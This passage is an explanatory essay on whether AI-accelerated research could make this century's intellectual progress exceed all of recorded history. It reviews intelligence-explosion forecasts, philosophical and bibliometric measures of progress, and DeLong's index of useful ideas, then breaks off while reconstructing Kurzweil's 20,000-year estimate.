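# Could this century's intellectual progress exceed all of recorded history, and how quickly?

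## What the claim says and who has made it

Intellectual progress is growth in what a civilisation knows, understands or can do, in science, mathematics, technology or any other field. Until recently nearly all of it came from human researchers, whose number grows slowly. Artificial intelligence (AI) that does research itself could remove that limit, and some forecasters expect it to make discovery many times faster. The question is whether the 21st century could produce more intellectual progress than all of recorded history before it, and whether most of that progress could arrive within a few years. Recorded history before this century covers about five thousand years, starting with the first writing around 3000 BC.

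### Three claims of rising strength

People discussing this subject often mix up three forecasts. The mildest is that AI will make research several times faster. Three years of research at five times the usual speed would yield fifteen years' worth of discoveries and put the world twelve years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

A bolder forecast fits a century of progress into a decade. This takes a tenfold speed-up that lasts ten years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it likely once AI can do the work of human researchers. Many specialists take a speed-up of that size seriously. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2023, and 53% of those who answered gave at least even odds to a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster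 over less than five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*

The strongest forecast is that a short period could produce more intellectual progress than all of recorded history. Faster research doesn't guarantee this, even if it fits a century of progress into a decade. If AI produced exactly as much progress in ten years as the world made between 1925 and 2025, that decade couldn't exceed all of recorded history, which includes that same century and about forty-nine earlier ones.

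"A century of progress" can also mean another hundred years of growth at the usual percentage rate. Whether that much progress exceeds all of recorded history's then depends on whether one counts the amount added or the proportional growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse take 1.25% a year as the normal growth rate of technology, which multiplies its level by about three and a half in a century. Suppose a stock of knowledge rose from 1 to 10 over recorded history and then from 10 to 35 in a single AI-driven decade. The decade added 25 units, compared with 9 over all of history, but it multiplied the stock only three and a half times, compared with ten times over history.

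The answer depends partly on how one measures progress, how much research effort AI could supply, and how many new ideas the extra effort would yield. Some steps in research, such as growing cells or building a particle accelerator, take time however much thinking goes into them, so they may limit how fast progress can go.

### The vocabulary of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year, so a stock of 100 that grows at 2% reaches 102 after one year. The doubling time is how long the stock takes to become twice as large. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 100% doubles every year.

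Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant, so each doubling takes the same time. At 2% a year, a stock of 100 becomes 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. Growth is super-exponential when the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If three successive doublings take 32, 16 and 8 years, the stock grows eightfold in 56 years, compared with 96 years if every doubling took 32. If the doubling time kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 years, which is a good reason to think that real growth of this kind must eventually reach a limit.

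Economists seldom try to measure knowledge directly. They usually use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, as a stand-in for the level of technology. A bakery that makes 8,000 loaves a week one year and 8,100 the next, with the same staff and ovens, has raised its total factor productivity by 1.25%. If the whole economy's total factor productivity grew at that rate every year, it would double about every 56 years.

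An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. Say that one system needs twelve months to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each further step is equally hard, the successor needs six months for the next design and the system after that needs three. Three rounds take 21 months, and the newest system works eight times as fast as the original. The loop can also fizzle. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a case in which the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and progress slows from the moment it begins. Other sceptics grant that the software could improve quickly but expect the design and manufacture of computer chips to hold everything back, an objection that the research organisation Forethought takes up in *Will AI R&D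 Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Most people in the field would call takeoff fast if AI systems went from doing the work of a thousand researchers to doing the work of a million in six months, and slow if that took fifteen years. The terms are used loosely. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, used "intelligence explosion" for a fairly rapid version of the whole transition, ending in systems far more capable than all of humanity together. People have long disagreed about how fast takeoff would be. The best-known debate was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden jump, and Paul Christiano, who expects something more gradual, though Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

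### From ultraintelligent machines to a compressed century

The idea that machines might quickly surpass human thinkers is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, according to a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The British statistician I. J. Good connected the idea to the pace of science.

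In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Then, he wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", with medicine making giant strides every month. In a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling that would limit machines to useful but uninspired work, but he thought the odds were against it.

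Three years later Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

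The premises are hard to fault, but they don't establish the conclusion because they leave open how large each improvement would be. If a machine designs a successor 1% better than itself, that successor designs one 0.5% better, and the gains keep halving, Good's premises are satisfied but the total improvement is only about 2%. Good also expected science to go faster than ever before, but he didn't estimate how much it would discover in total.

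In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the 21st century would see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He reached this figure by assuming that the rate of progress doubles about every decade and that this acceleration is itself speeding up. If the figure is right, the century's progress will exceed that of all recorded history, which spans about 5,000 years, nearly all of them with much slower progress than in 2001.

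Kurzweil extrapolates from past technological change. He wrote that the 19th century brought more of it than the nine centuries before, and that the first twenty years of the 20th brought more than the whole of the 19th. Such comparisons are hard to check without an agreed way of counting change. His figures for computing are much firmer. Computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. This growth is super-exponential, but it is in only one technology, and cheap computation doesn't by itself speed up philosophy or drug development.

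Twenty years after Kurzweil described a trend, Karnofsky proposed a mechanism. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) described AI that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology, which he named PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He argued that a shortage of minds limits innovation. Computers had already helped with research, but people still had to do the essential parts, and the number of people grows only so fast. Software that could do the whole job could also copy itself, so more ideas would lead to more AI researchers, who would have more ideas. This loop requires less of AI than Good's does, because the systems needn't become cleverer than people. They only need to be as good as people at finding cheaper ways to run more AI systems.

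In *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* Karnofsky gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His summary of the series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, comes close to the claim about recorded history. In it he judged the last few hundred years more eventful than the several million before them, and thought that with AI the next few decades "could be the most eventful of all". But neither eventfulness nor the phrase "most important century" refers to an amount of knowledge. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* Karnofsky gave the phrase two meanings. The first is that humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, which he gave at least a 50% chance if something like PASTA arrives. The second is that civilisations with fixed values come to fill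 the galaxy for billions of years, which he gave at least a 25% chance on the same condition. Either could happen without this century's discoveries exceeding all earlier ones combined, so these odds can't serve as odds for the claim about recorded history.

An intelligence explosion in the strict sense takes place inside AI research, so it would have to spread to other fields to rival recorded history. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, confidently forecasts that superintelligent systems would first solve robotics and then make dramatic leaps across other fields within years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, looked at biology in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumed millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asked what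 they would do for biology.

Amodei starts from the observation that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of these are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Scientists could often have made them earlier. Biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei took this as a sign that a shortage of talent limits progress. He guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and have to build on each other. He acknowledges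 that these are guesses, and his company builds the systems in question. His estimates cover only biology and neuroscience.

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the forecast to technology in general, a term they use broadly to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. To illustrate a tenfold speed-up, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years of 1925. On this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold in four years.

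If every process sped up equally, the same history would run faster, but the authors worry that people wouldn't speed up. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They also picture the century taking its normal hundred years, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask the reader to imagine everything the world would ordinarily discover by 2125 arriving within ten years. A footnote adds that this "may well be an understatement", since a conservative version of their model, which ignores physical bottlenecks, gives more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. If progress went that far, they suggest, the better comparison would be with the last thousand years, which brought the printing press, calculus, the laws of motion,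 the steam engine, evolution by natural selection, democracy, the abolition of slavery and the scientific method. Those thousand years are only a fifth of recorded history. Judging by that list, they contain a good deal more than a fifth of its progress, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't say how much more.

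## Ways to measure intellectual progress

Estimating how much of history's progress came in the last thousand years, or how much would fit into an AI-driven decade, requires something to count. People have counted papers, scientists, great discoveries and economic gains. Philosophers have proposed more careful definitions of progress, but these are harder to turn into numbers. By some measures, this century has already produced more progress than all earlier recorded history without much help from AI, while by others even a thousandfold increase in research output wouldn't be enough.

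### Papers and researchers

Publications are the easiest thing to count. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines four databases, the longest of which goes back to the 17th century, and finds that the total number of publications has grown by 4.10% a year on average, doubling every 17.3 years. The total doubled every 24.5 years up to the end of the Napoleonic Wars, every 12.6 years during the Industrial Revolution, every 18.7 years between 1881 and 1952, and every 14 years since then.

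A total that doubles every 14 years grows as much in any 14 years as in all the time before them. If the world had published 50 million papers by 2000, it would have published 100 million by 2014, half of them in the new century. On this measure, the 21st century overtook all earlier centuries in about 2014, and if the trend continued, the total in 2100 would be about 140 times what it was in 2000. The databases leave out the manuscripts and tablets of earlier ages, but these would add little to a total in the hundreds of millions. A scientist with a forty-year career would see the total double nearly three times. Since every recent generation has seen such doublings, another one wouldn't show whether AI had brought anything unusual.

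Publication counts are useful because they cover many fields over a long period, and most academic researchers publish what they find. But a paper that founds a field counts the same as one that nobody reads, and researchers can raise the count by splitting one result into several papers. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge that anyone can act on. Some studies also find that the average paper has become less disruptive to earlier work. If so, a paper from 2010 may represent less progress than one from 1950.

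One could instead count researcher-years, where one person doing research for one year adds one. This count includes work that never reaches a journal, such as military and company research. But it measures effort rather than results, so a thousand people who spend ten years on a dead end still add 10,000 researcher-years.

Paper counts and researcher-years are closely related. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists which found that, after adjusting for co-authorship, papers per scientist had not risen in a century. The growth in papers therefore mostly reflects a growing number of scientists. For AI, researcher-years are a particularly bad measure of progress, because a company that ran ten million AI researchers for a year would add ten million researcher-years even if they discovered nothing.

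### First-rate findings

Most findings are routine, so it makes sense to give the important ones more weight. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who spent decades studying how the number of important findings grows, argued in *Quality Retardation* (2006) that the higher the standard, the more slowly the number of findings that meet it will grow.

Rescher gave this idea a mathematical form. For important work he used what he called Rousseau's Law, which puts the number of important publications at the square root of the total. For the very best work he proposed a logarithm:

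F = k × log Q

Here Q is the total number of findings, F is the number of first-rate ones and k is a constant. The logarithm of a number is how many tens multiply together to make it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. Each time the total grows tenfold, the number of first-rate findings rises by k.

The table shows this calculation for a world with 100 million findings, with k set to 1,000 for illustration. The second row uses a less strict standard, the total raised to the power 0.75. The last column assumes the total doubles every 14 years.

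| Standard | Number among 100 million findings | Number if total output grows a thousandfold | Years for the number to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 100 million | 100 billion | 14 |
| Good (power 0.75) | 1 million | 178 million | 19 |
| Important (square root) | 10,000 | 316,000 | 28 |
| First-rate (logarithm) | 8,000 | 11,000 | about 370 |

If AI raised total output a thousandfold, the world would gain about thirty times as many important findings as it had before under the square-root rule. Under Rescher's logarithmic rule, it would add only 3,000 first-rate findings to the existing 8,000. If Rescher's rule is right, AI probably couldn't produce more first-rate discoveries than all of recorded history, however many papers it writes.

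The evidence for the logarithmic rule is indirect. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that Rescher observed first-rate discoveries arriving at a roughly steady rate while the resources put into science grew exponentially. Together, these trends imply that the total number of such discoveries grows with the logarithm of resources. Cotton-Barratt points to a similar pattern in American drug approvals, but expects the rule to break down at the beginning of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower.

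*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the principle on 19th-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors. In the mature periods of both subjects, the number of first-rate contributors grew as the logarithm of the total. In the early periods, the square root of the total seemed to fit better, so it might be the better guide if AI kept opening new fields. Wagner-Döbler also found that the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics grew at least as fast as the effort put in, so the slowdown seems to affect only first-rate work.

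Some of the steadiness that Rescher saw may also come from the way people list first-rate discoveries. People usually judge what is first-rate by comparison with other work of the time. For example, the Nobel committee awards one physics prize a year however many discoveries physicists make, so a list of prizewinning discoveries would grow steadily even if physics were speeding up.

Citations can be used to weigh findings without a committee, but their value changes over time. *The Memory of Science* (Pan, 2016) reported that the number of publications grows by 4% a year and the number of references in each by 1.8%, so the supply of citations grows by nearly 6% a year and 100 citations are easier to collect than they used to be. Scientists also cite work to attack it. A review of Rescher's *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of authors who repeatedly cite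 someone they regard as a charlatan.

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) measures knowledge as the reduction of uncertainty in the network that citations form, rather than by counting citations. Across 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents, the networks grew exponentially, but this measure of knowledge grew by about the same amount each year. *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (2021) reported a similar pattern in most disciplines between 1970 and 2020.

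Taken at face value, this result would mean that the world learned about as much between 1900 and 1920 as between 2000 and 2020, though the later period produced roughly a hundred times as many papers. That isn't absurd for physics, where the earlier period brought general relativity and the discovery of the atomic nucleus, but it is harder to believe of biology. If knowledge has grown at a constant rate since 1800, the 21st century would add only half as much at that rate as the previous two centuries did. Research running ten times as fast would match those two centuries in twenty years.

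### The practical value of ideas

Another option is to measure what ideas let people do. The philosopher Heather Douglas defines scientific progress as a growing capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002). Economists similarly use total factor productivity as a stand-in for technology. The economist Brad DeLong has built an index of the value of useful ideas that goes back thousands of years.

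This approach makes it possible to compare very different ideas on one scale. A vaccine and a better way to organise a warehouse both count because they let people get more out of the same resources, while a paper with no practical effect counts for nothing. But the approach undervalues some of the deepest ideas, which have no use, or none for a long time. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for over two thousand years before computers began using them to encrypt messages. An index of practical value would place most of that progress in the late 20th century, and would give almost no credit to the discovery that the universe is expanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a definition in effect turns scientific progress into technological progress.

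Delay matters even more when discovery is fast. People have to build factories and retrain workers before a new idea raises output. If AI made a century's worth of discoveries in five years, much of their practical value might take decades to appear, and an economic index would show a long, gradual rise instead of a short burst of discovery.

### What philosophers mean by progress

The measures described so far don't take into account what a theory claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason counts of papers and citations can't define progress. A heavily cited paper has influenced its field, but it may have moved it in the wrong direction.

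It is surprisingly hard to say which direction counts as progress, because science can progress without arriving at a true theory. *Scientific Progress*, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, describes how this happened with models of the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, J. J. Thomson thought electrons sat in a spread-out positive charge, and Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr each replaced the model before theirs. Each theory improved on the last, though all of them are strictly false.

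Ilkka Niiniluoto measures scientific progress by how much closer theories come to the truth. He gives each theory a score between 0 and 1 based on how similar the world it describes is to the real one, and science makes progress when the score rises. The score can fall even when people learn something true. Suppose astronomers believe that there are either 9 or 20 planets, and then learn that there are either 8 or 20, which is true because there are 8. They will conclude that there are 20, which is further from the truth than what they believed before.

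This kind of score comes closest to a real measurement of progress, but it works for only one question at a time. It can compare Newton's theory with Einstein's, because both answer the same questions, but comparing Newton's with Darwin's makes little sense. David Miller has argued that restating two theories in a different language can reverse their ranking. Since the score can't go above 1, a science that has risen from 0.2 to 0.7 can never gain as much again. Niiniluoto would reply that scientists can always ask deeper questions, but each of those has its own score, and nobody knows how to add the scores up.

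Larry Laudan, following Thomas Kuhn, preferred to measure progress by counting problems solved. He credited a theory for the number and importance of the problems it solves, and subtracted for the difficulties it creates or leaves. Bohr's model of the atom did well by this standard because it explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. Laudan's approach also allows for losses, since a new theory may abandon some problems the old one handled. But it is unclear what counts as one problem. Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, which could count as one solution or as infinitely many, one for Mars's position at each moment.

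Laudan judged solutions by the standards of the scientists involved and didn't require them to be true. Alexander Bird considers this a serious mistake. The medieval scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and Bird doesn't think that explaining this supposed effect would have been progress.

Bird holds that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, meaning beliefs that are true and that scientists have good evidence for. On his view, even a false theory can contribute true claims, such as the claim that a formula is approximately right. Knowledge in this sense accumulates, which makes it attractive for comparing periods, but some of it is trivial. Dellsén gives the example that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks around the city, a correlation that explains nothing. Bird (2022), in *Scientific progress as the accumulation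 of scientific knowledge*, counts modest additions as progress even when they bring no new understanding, and elsewhere he gives the example of cataloguing stars. If every such fact counted equally, an automatic telescope that recorded a billion stars could add more in a few years than the whole history of science.

Dellsén thinks progress is growth in understanding, which means grasping how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. When Einstein explained in 1905 why pollen grains jitter in water, he relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative. Dellsén counts this as progress even if the explanation didn't yet amount to knowledge. Bird's counterexample is the discovery of X-rays in 1895, which was plainly progress although it didn't explain anything at first.

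These philosophers mostly ask whether a given step is progress, but a forecast about centuries also requires estimating how large the steps are. Their definitions work better as filters for deciding which papers or discoveries to leave out of a count.

### Hard cases

Any measure that counts separate results could understate progress in a period when many new theories unify earlier findings. If a physicist published a theory from which a thousand earlier results followed, much as Newton's theory brought together Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's laws of falling bodies, understanding would rise enormously. But the number of publications would rise by only one, and accumulated knowledge would rise little, because the earlier results would still be true and scientists already knew them. Knowledge measured by how much a student has to learn would even fall, since the student could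 learn one theory instead of a thousand results. The Notre Dame review raises a similar objection to Rescher's view that new data always make theories more complex, because entirely new concepts can remove old complexity.

Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other biologists rediscovered them in 1900. Measuring progress by papers or researcher-years counts the discovery twice. Hardly anyone knew of Mendel's work in 1899, however, so there is a case for counting the rediscovery too. Dellsén suggests in *The Noetic Approach* that progress consists in making information public so that people can understand more, and by that standard the rediscovery deserves most of the credit. Duplication could be a much bigger problem with AI. If a million copies of one system work on similar questions, many may find the same thing, and a count of their results would need to leave out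 the repeats.

A whole field can also turn out to be wrong. Unreliable observations led the French physicist René Blondlot to believe he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. N-rays don't exist, but the papers about them remain in the total, which can never go down. On Laudan's account, the work might even have been progress for as long as physicists took the rays seriously. Bird would say it never added any knowledge except, eventually, that N-rays don't exist. Nobody could have been sure of this at the time, so any estimate of very recent progress is provisional. The faster research moves, the more of its results will be too new for anyone to have tested properly.

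Moral and political ideas are even harder to measure. The historian George Sarton wrote in 1936 that acquiring and organising scientific knowledge are "the only human activities which are truly cumulative and progressive". Yet MacAskill and Moorhouse include democracy and the abolition of slavery among the achievements of the last thousand years, and most people would agree that the arguments against slavery were an intellectual advance. If moral claims can be true, Bird's and Dellsén's definitions could in principle cover them. But nobody knows how to compare the value of those arguments with that of a theorem. It seems more honest to estimate progress in science and technology separately than to combine everything into one number, especially as AI may speed up some kinds of thought much more than others.

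Finally, suppose a computer proves a famous conjecture but no person can follow the proof. This case has become more pressing since AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026. The proof is progress for Laudan because it solves a problem, and for Bird because mathematicians who trust the program that checked it have good evidence that the theorem is true. On Dellsén's view it adds very little, since mathematicians can now predict that no search will turn up a counterexample but can't explain why. Most of the gain in understanding would come later, if people figure out how the proof works. AI could therefore increase knowledge far more than understanding.

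### The choice of scale

People who agree on what to count can still disagree about which scale to use. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess players are rated in Elo points, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so people often describe their progress as linear. Because Elo is a logarithmic measure of strength, the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

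Suppose a program starts level with a club player and gains 400 Elo points in each of three decades. The last decade adds 400 points, compared with 800 in the two before it. The program's odds of beating the club player start at 1 and rise to 10, 100 and then 1,000, so the last decade adds 900 to the odds, compared with 99 in the two before it. For the same games, the last decade's progress is half of all earlier progress when measured in Elo, but about nine times as much when measured in odds.

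Ord's other example is reliability, which can be measured by the average time between a system's mistakes or by the percentage of answers it gets right. The time between mistakes can grow to infinity while the percentage only rises to 100. He doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural, and intelligence is much vaguer to measure than chess.

We face the same choice when deciding whether to measure the amount added or proportional growth. Going from 10 to 20 adds ten times as much as going from 1 to 2, but both steps double the stock. Measuring proportional growth is equivalent to putting the stock on a logarithmic scale, like Elo, and measuring the amount added on that scale.

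Exceeding all of recorded history is much harder if progress is measured by proportional growth than by the amount added. Suppose a stock of knowledge rose from 1 to 1,024 over recorded history, which is ten doublings. The stock would exceed history in the amount added by doubling once more, to about 2,000. To exceed history in proportional growth, it would have to double more than ten more times and pass a million. If it doubled every 14 years, the first would take 14 years and the second just over 140.

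The amount added is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "more progress than all of recorded history", because they picture adding up discoveries. Proportional growth makes more sense if each doubling of knowledge benefits people about as much as the last. Economics provides some support for this. Cotton-Barratt notes that quality of life seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of consumption, so doubling income helps a poor person and a rich person about equally.

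Proportional growth is also less sensitive to how important a paper must be to count. Suppose the number of papers doubles every 14 years, and the number of important papers is the square root of the total. Important papers then double every 28 years, so the number added takes twice as long to exceed the number written in the past. But taking the square root halves the number of doublings in both the past and the future, so a comparison of proportional growth gives the same result for important papers as for all papers.

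However, proportional growth depends heavily on how much people knew at the start. In the example above, if the stock in 3000 BC had been 32 instead of 1, recorded history would contain five doublings instead of ten, and the later period would need only half as many to match it. The amount added would hardly change. People in 3000 BC already knew how to farm, build towns and work metal, so their stock of knowledge was well above zero, but nobody can say how far above.

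## How much progress recorded history holds and what growth would exceed it

Nobody can measure what people knew in 3000 BC, but DeLong has tried to guess how much their knowledge let them do. His index covers the past 75,000 years and sets the value of the world's useful ideas at 1 in 1870. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he puts that value at 0.081 in 3000 BC and 27.1 in 2024. By useful ideas he means ways of manipulating nature and organising people to work together, and he counts them only once people have put them to use and spread them around the world.

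### An index of useful ideas

DeLong multiplies average income per head by the square root of world population:

H = y × √P

DeLong's index is H = y√P, where y is income per head and P is population, rescaled so that 1870 equals 1. His 2022 table gives an income of $900 a year and a population of 15 million for 3000 BC, and an income of $1,300 and a population of 1,300 million for 1870. With population in millions, 900 × √15 is about 3,490 and 1,300 × √1,300 is about 46,900. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.074 for 3000 BC, which he has since raised to 0.081.

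A measure of progress has to include population because, for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. DeLong estimates that average income was about $900 in both 3000 BC and AD 1000, while the population grew twentyfold. An index of income alone would show no progress over four thousand years that brought iron tools, the alphabet and Greek geometry. Total output, on the other hand, can grow without progress. If the population doubled and everyone lived as their parents had, output would double without a single new idea. DeLong uses the square root of population as a compromise, because more people have to share the same land but each also adds labor and ideas.

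| Year | Index | Average growth a year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | 0.081 | |
| 1000 BC | 0.147 | 0.030% |
| AD 150 | 0.29 | 0.060% |
| 800 | 0.31 | 0.007% |
| 1500 | 0.46 | 0.056% |
| 1770 | 0.71 | 0.17% |
| 1870 | 1.0 | 0.33% |
| 2024 | 27.1 | 2.1% |

Working back from 2024 at 2.1% a year gives an index of about 16.5 in 2000. Measured by the amount added, about 94% of the progress between 3000 BC and 2000 came after 1870, and nearly 90% came in the 20th century. About 98% came in the thousand years that MacAskill and Moorhouse chose for comparison. Progress is more evenly spread when measured by doublings. The index doubled about 7.7 times between 3000 BC and 2000, including 3.6 times before 1870 and roughly 5.6 times in the last thousand years.

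DeLong calls all of these figures guesses rather than numbers. According to *How Much Wealthier Are We Today þan Our Counterparts of the Past* (2022), censuses support the population figure for 1870, demographers' informed guesses cover 800 to 1770, and anything earlier is simply a guess. He infers the $900 partly from skeletons, which show that poor nutrition stunted the typical child of the farming age by three inches or more. The modern figures contain slips too. The 2022 table lists the index at 27 in 2020, but the income and population it lists for that year give 22.6.

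He also has doubts about the idea behind the index. In *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026), he calls the guesses "not just empirically but conceptually shaky" and offers to adopt better ones from anyone who has them. He also revises the growth rates to less than 3% a century before 800, 8% a century from 800 to 1600, 20% a century until 1775, 80% over the following century and 2% a year since. Compounded, these rates raise the index at most about 170-fold between 3000 BC and 2000. The revision makes little difference here, since the older figures raise it about 200-fold.

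### Two thresholds

Measured by the amount added, the 21st century exceeds recorded history once it adds more to the index than the previous five thousand years did. The index rose from 0.08 to 16.5 over those years, a gain of about 16.4, so it has to reach about 32.8 this century, almost exactly double its level in 2000. At 2.1% growth a year, it doubles in 33 years and reaches that level in about 2033. This requires no acceleration, and no help from AI beyond whatever is needed to keep growth at its usual rate.

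The first third of the 20th century also added more than all earlier recorded history, since the index stood at about 1.9 in 1900 and had doubled by about 1933. At a steady 2.1% a year, every later third of a century also adds more than all the recorded history before it.

Proportional growth sets a much higher bar. The index rose about 200-fold between 3000 BC and 2000, so it would have to rise 200-fold again by 2100, from 16.5 to about 3,300. The growth rate g that achieves this satisfies

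(1 + g)¹⁰⁰ = 200

and comes to about 5.5% a year. Growth of 2.1% yields only an eightfold rise in a century and wouldn't reach 200-fold until the 2250s. More than a quarter of the century has also gone by at the ordinary rate. The index will be near 29 in 2027, and getting from there to 3,300 in the remaining 73 years takes about 6.7% a year, or a doubling every 10.7 years. Growth would have to triple almost immediately and stay there. If the acceleration came later, it would have to be larger (a later section works out how long the job takes at faster rates).

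### How much the guesses matter

DeLong says he isn't firmly committed to the square root of population, so other powers are worth trying. A power of 0 gives income per head and a power of 1 gives total output. The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers a reason to choose a power in between. In its model, doubling the number of people on a fixed amount of land less than doubles output, and the shortfall depends on the share of income that goes to land. The level of technology can then be estimated by multiplying income per head by population raised to the power of that share. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of the share, which would make DeLong's one half somewhat high.

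The table below uses DeLong's 2022 figures, except for the square root row, which repeats the results above. Working back from 2020 at the average growth rates since 1870 gives an income of about $8,900 and a population of 6.1 billion in 2000.

| Power of population | Rise from 3000 BC to 2000 | Growth a year since 1870 | Century passes history by amount added | Growth needed to match history proportionally, 2000–2100 | Same, starting in 2027 |
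|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (income per head) | 10-fold | 1.5% | 2043 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| One third | 74-fold | 1.9% | 2037 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| One half (DeLong) | 200-fold | 2.1% | 2033 | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 1 (total output) | 4,100-fold | 2.7% | 2026 | 8.7% | 11% |

For every power in the table, ordinary growth is enough to exceed the amount of progress in recorded history, and the choice of power moves that threshold by less than twenty years. The choice matters far more for matching history's progress proportionally. The growth needed for that ranges from 2.3% to 8.7%, and in every row it is well above recent growth.

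A harder problem is that the index covers only necessities and simple conveniences. DeLong admits in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging* that he has no numbers for luxuries, culture or the techniques elites use to dominate everyone else. Nathan Rothschild, the richest private citizen of the early 19th century, died of an infected abscess that antibiotics could probably have cured. He would have given nearly his whole fortune for them, but income statistics count them at today's price.

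In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), DeLong tried to correct for new products. He estimated that three quarters of world spending went on things that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income since then by four. Applying the square-root formula to those older estimates gives a rise of about 310-fold between 3000 BC and 2000 without the correction and 1,200-fold with it. The correction raises the growth needed to match history proportionally over a century from 5.9% to 7.4% a year. More recently, he has suggested allowing a factor of ten for variety and four for longer lives, which would make people today 640 times as rich as their preindustrial ancestors instead of 16 times, though he wonders what such a number could mean.

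These corrections increase the growth measured over recorded history, and nearly all of the increase falls in the last two centuries. They therefore raise the proportional threshold but barely change the other threshold, which still takes about one doubling to reach. That doubling would probably come sooner, since the corrected index has been growing faster.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in this century uses a different unit, a year of progress at the 2001 rate. His essay doesn't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed by assuming that the rate doubles every decade and counting each whole decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then yields 20 years of progress (10 × 2), the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the ten decades.

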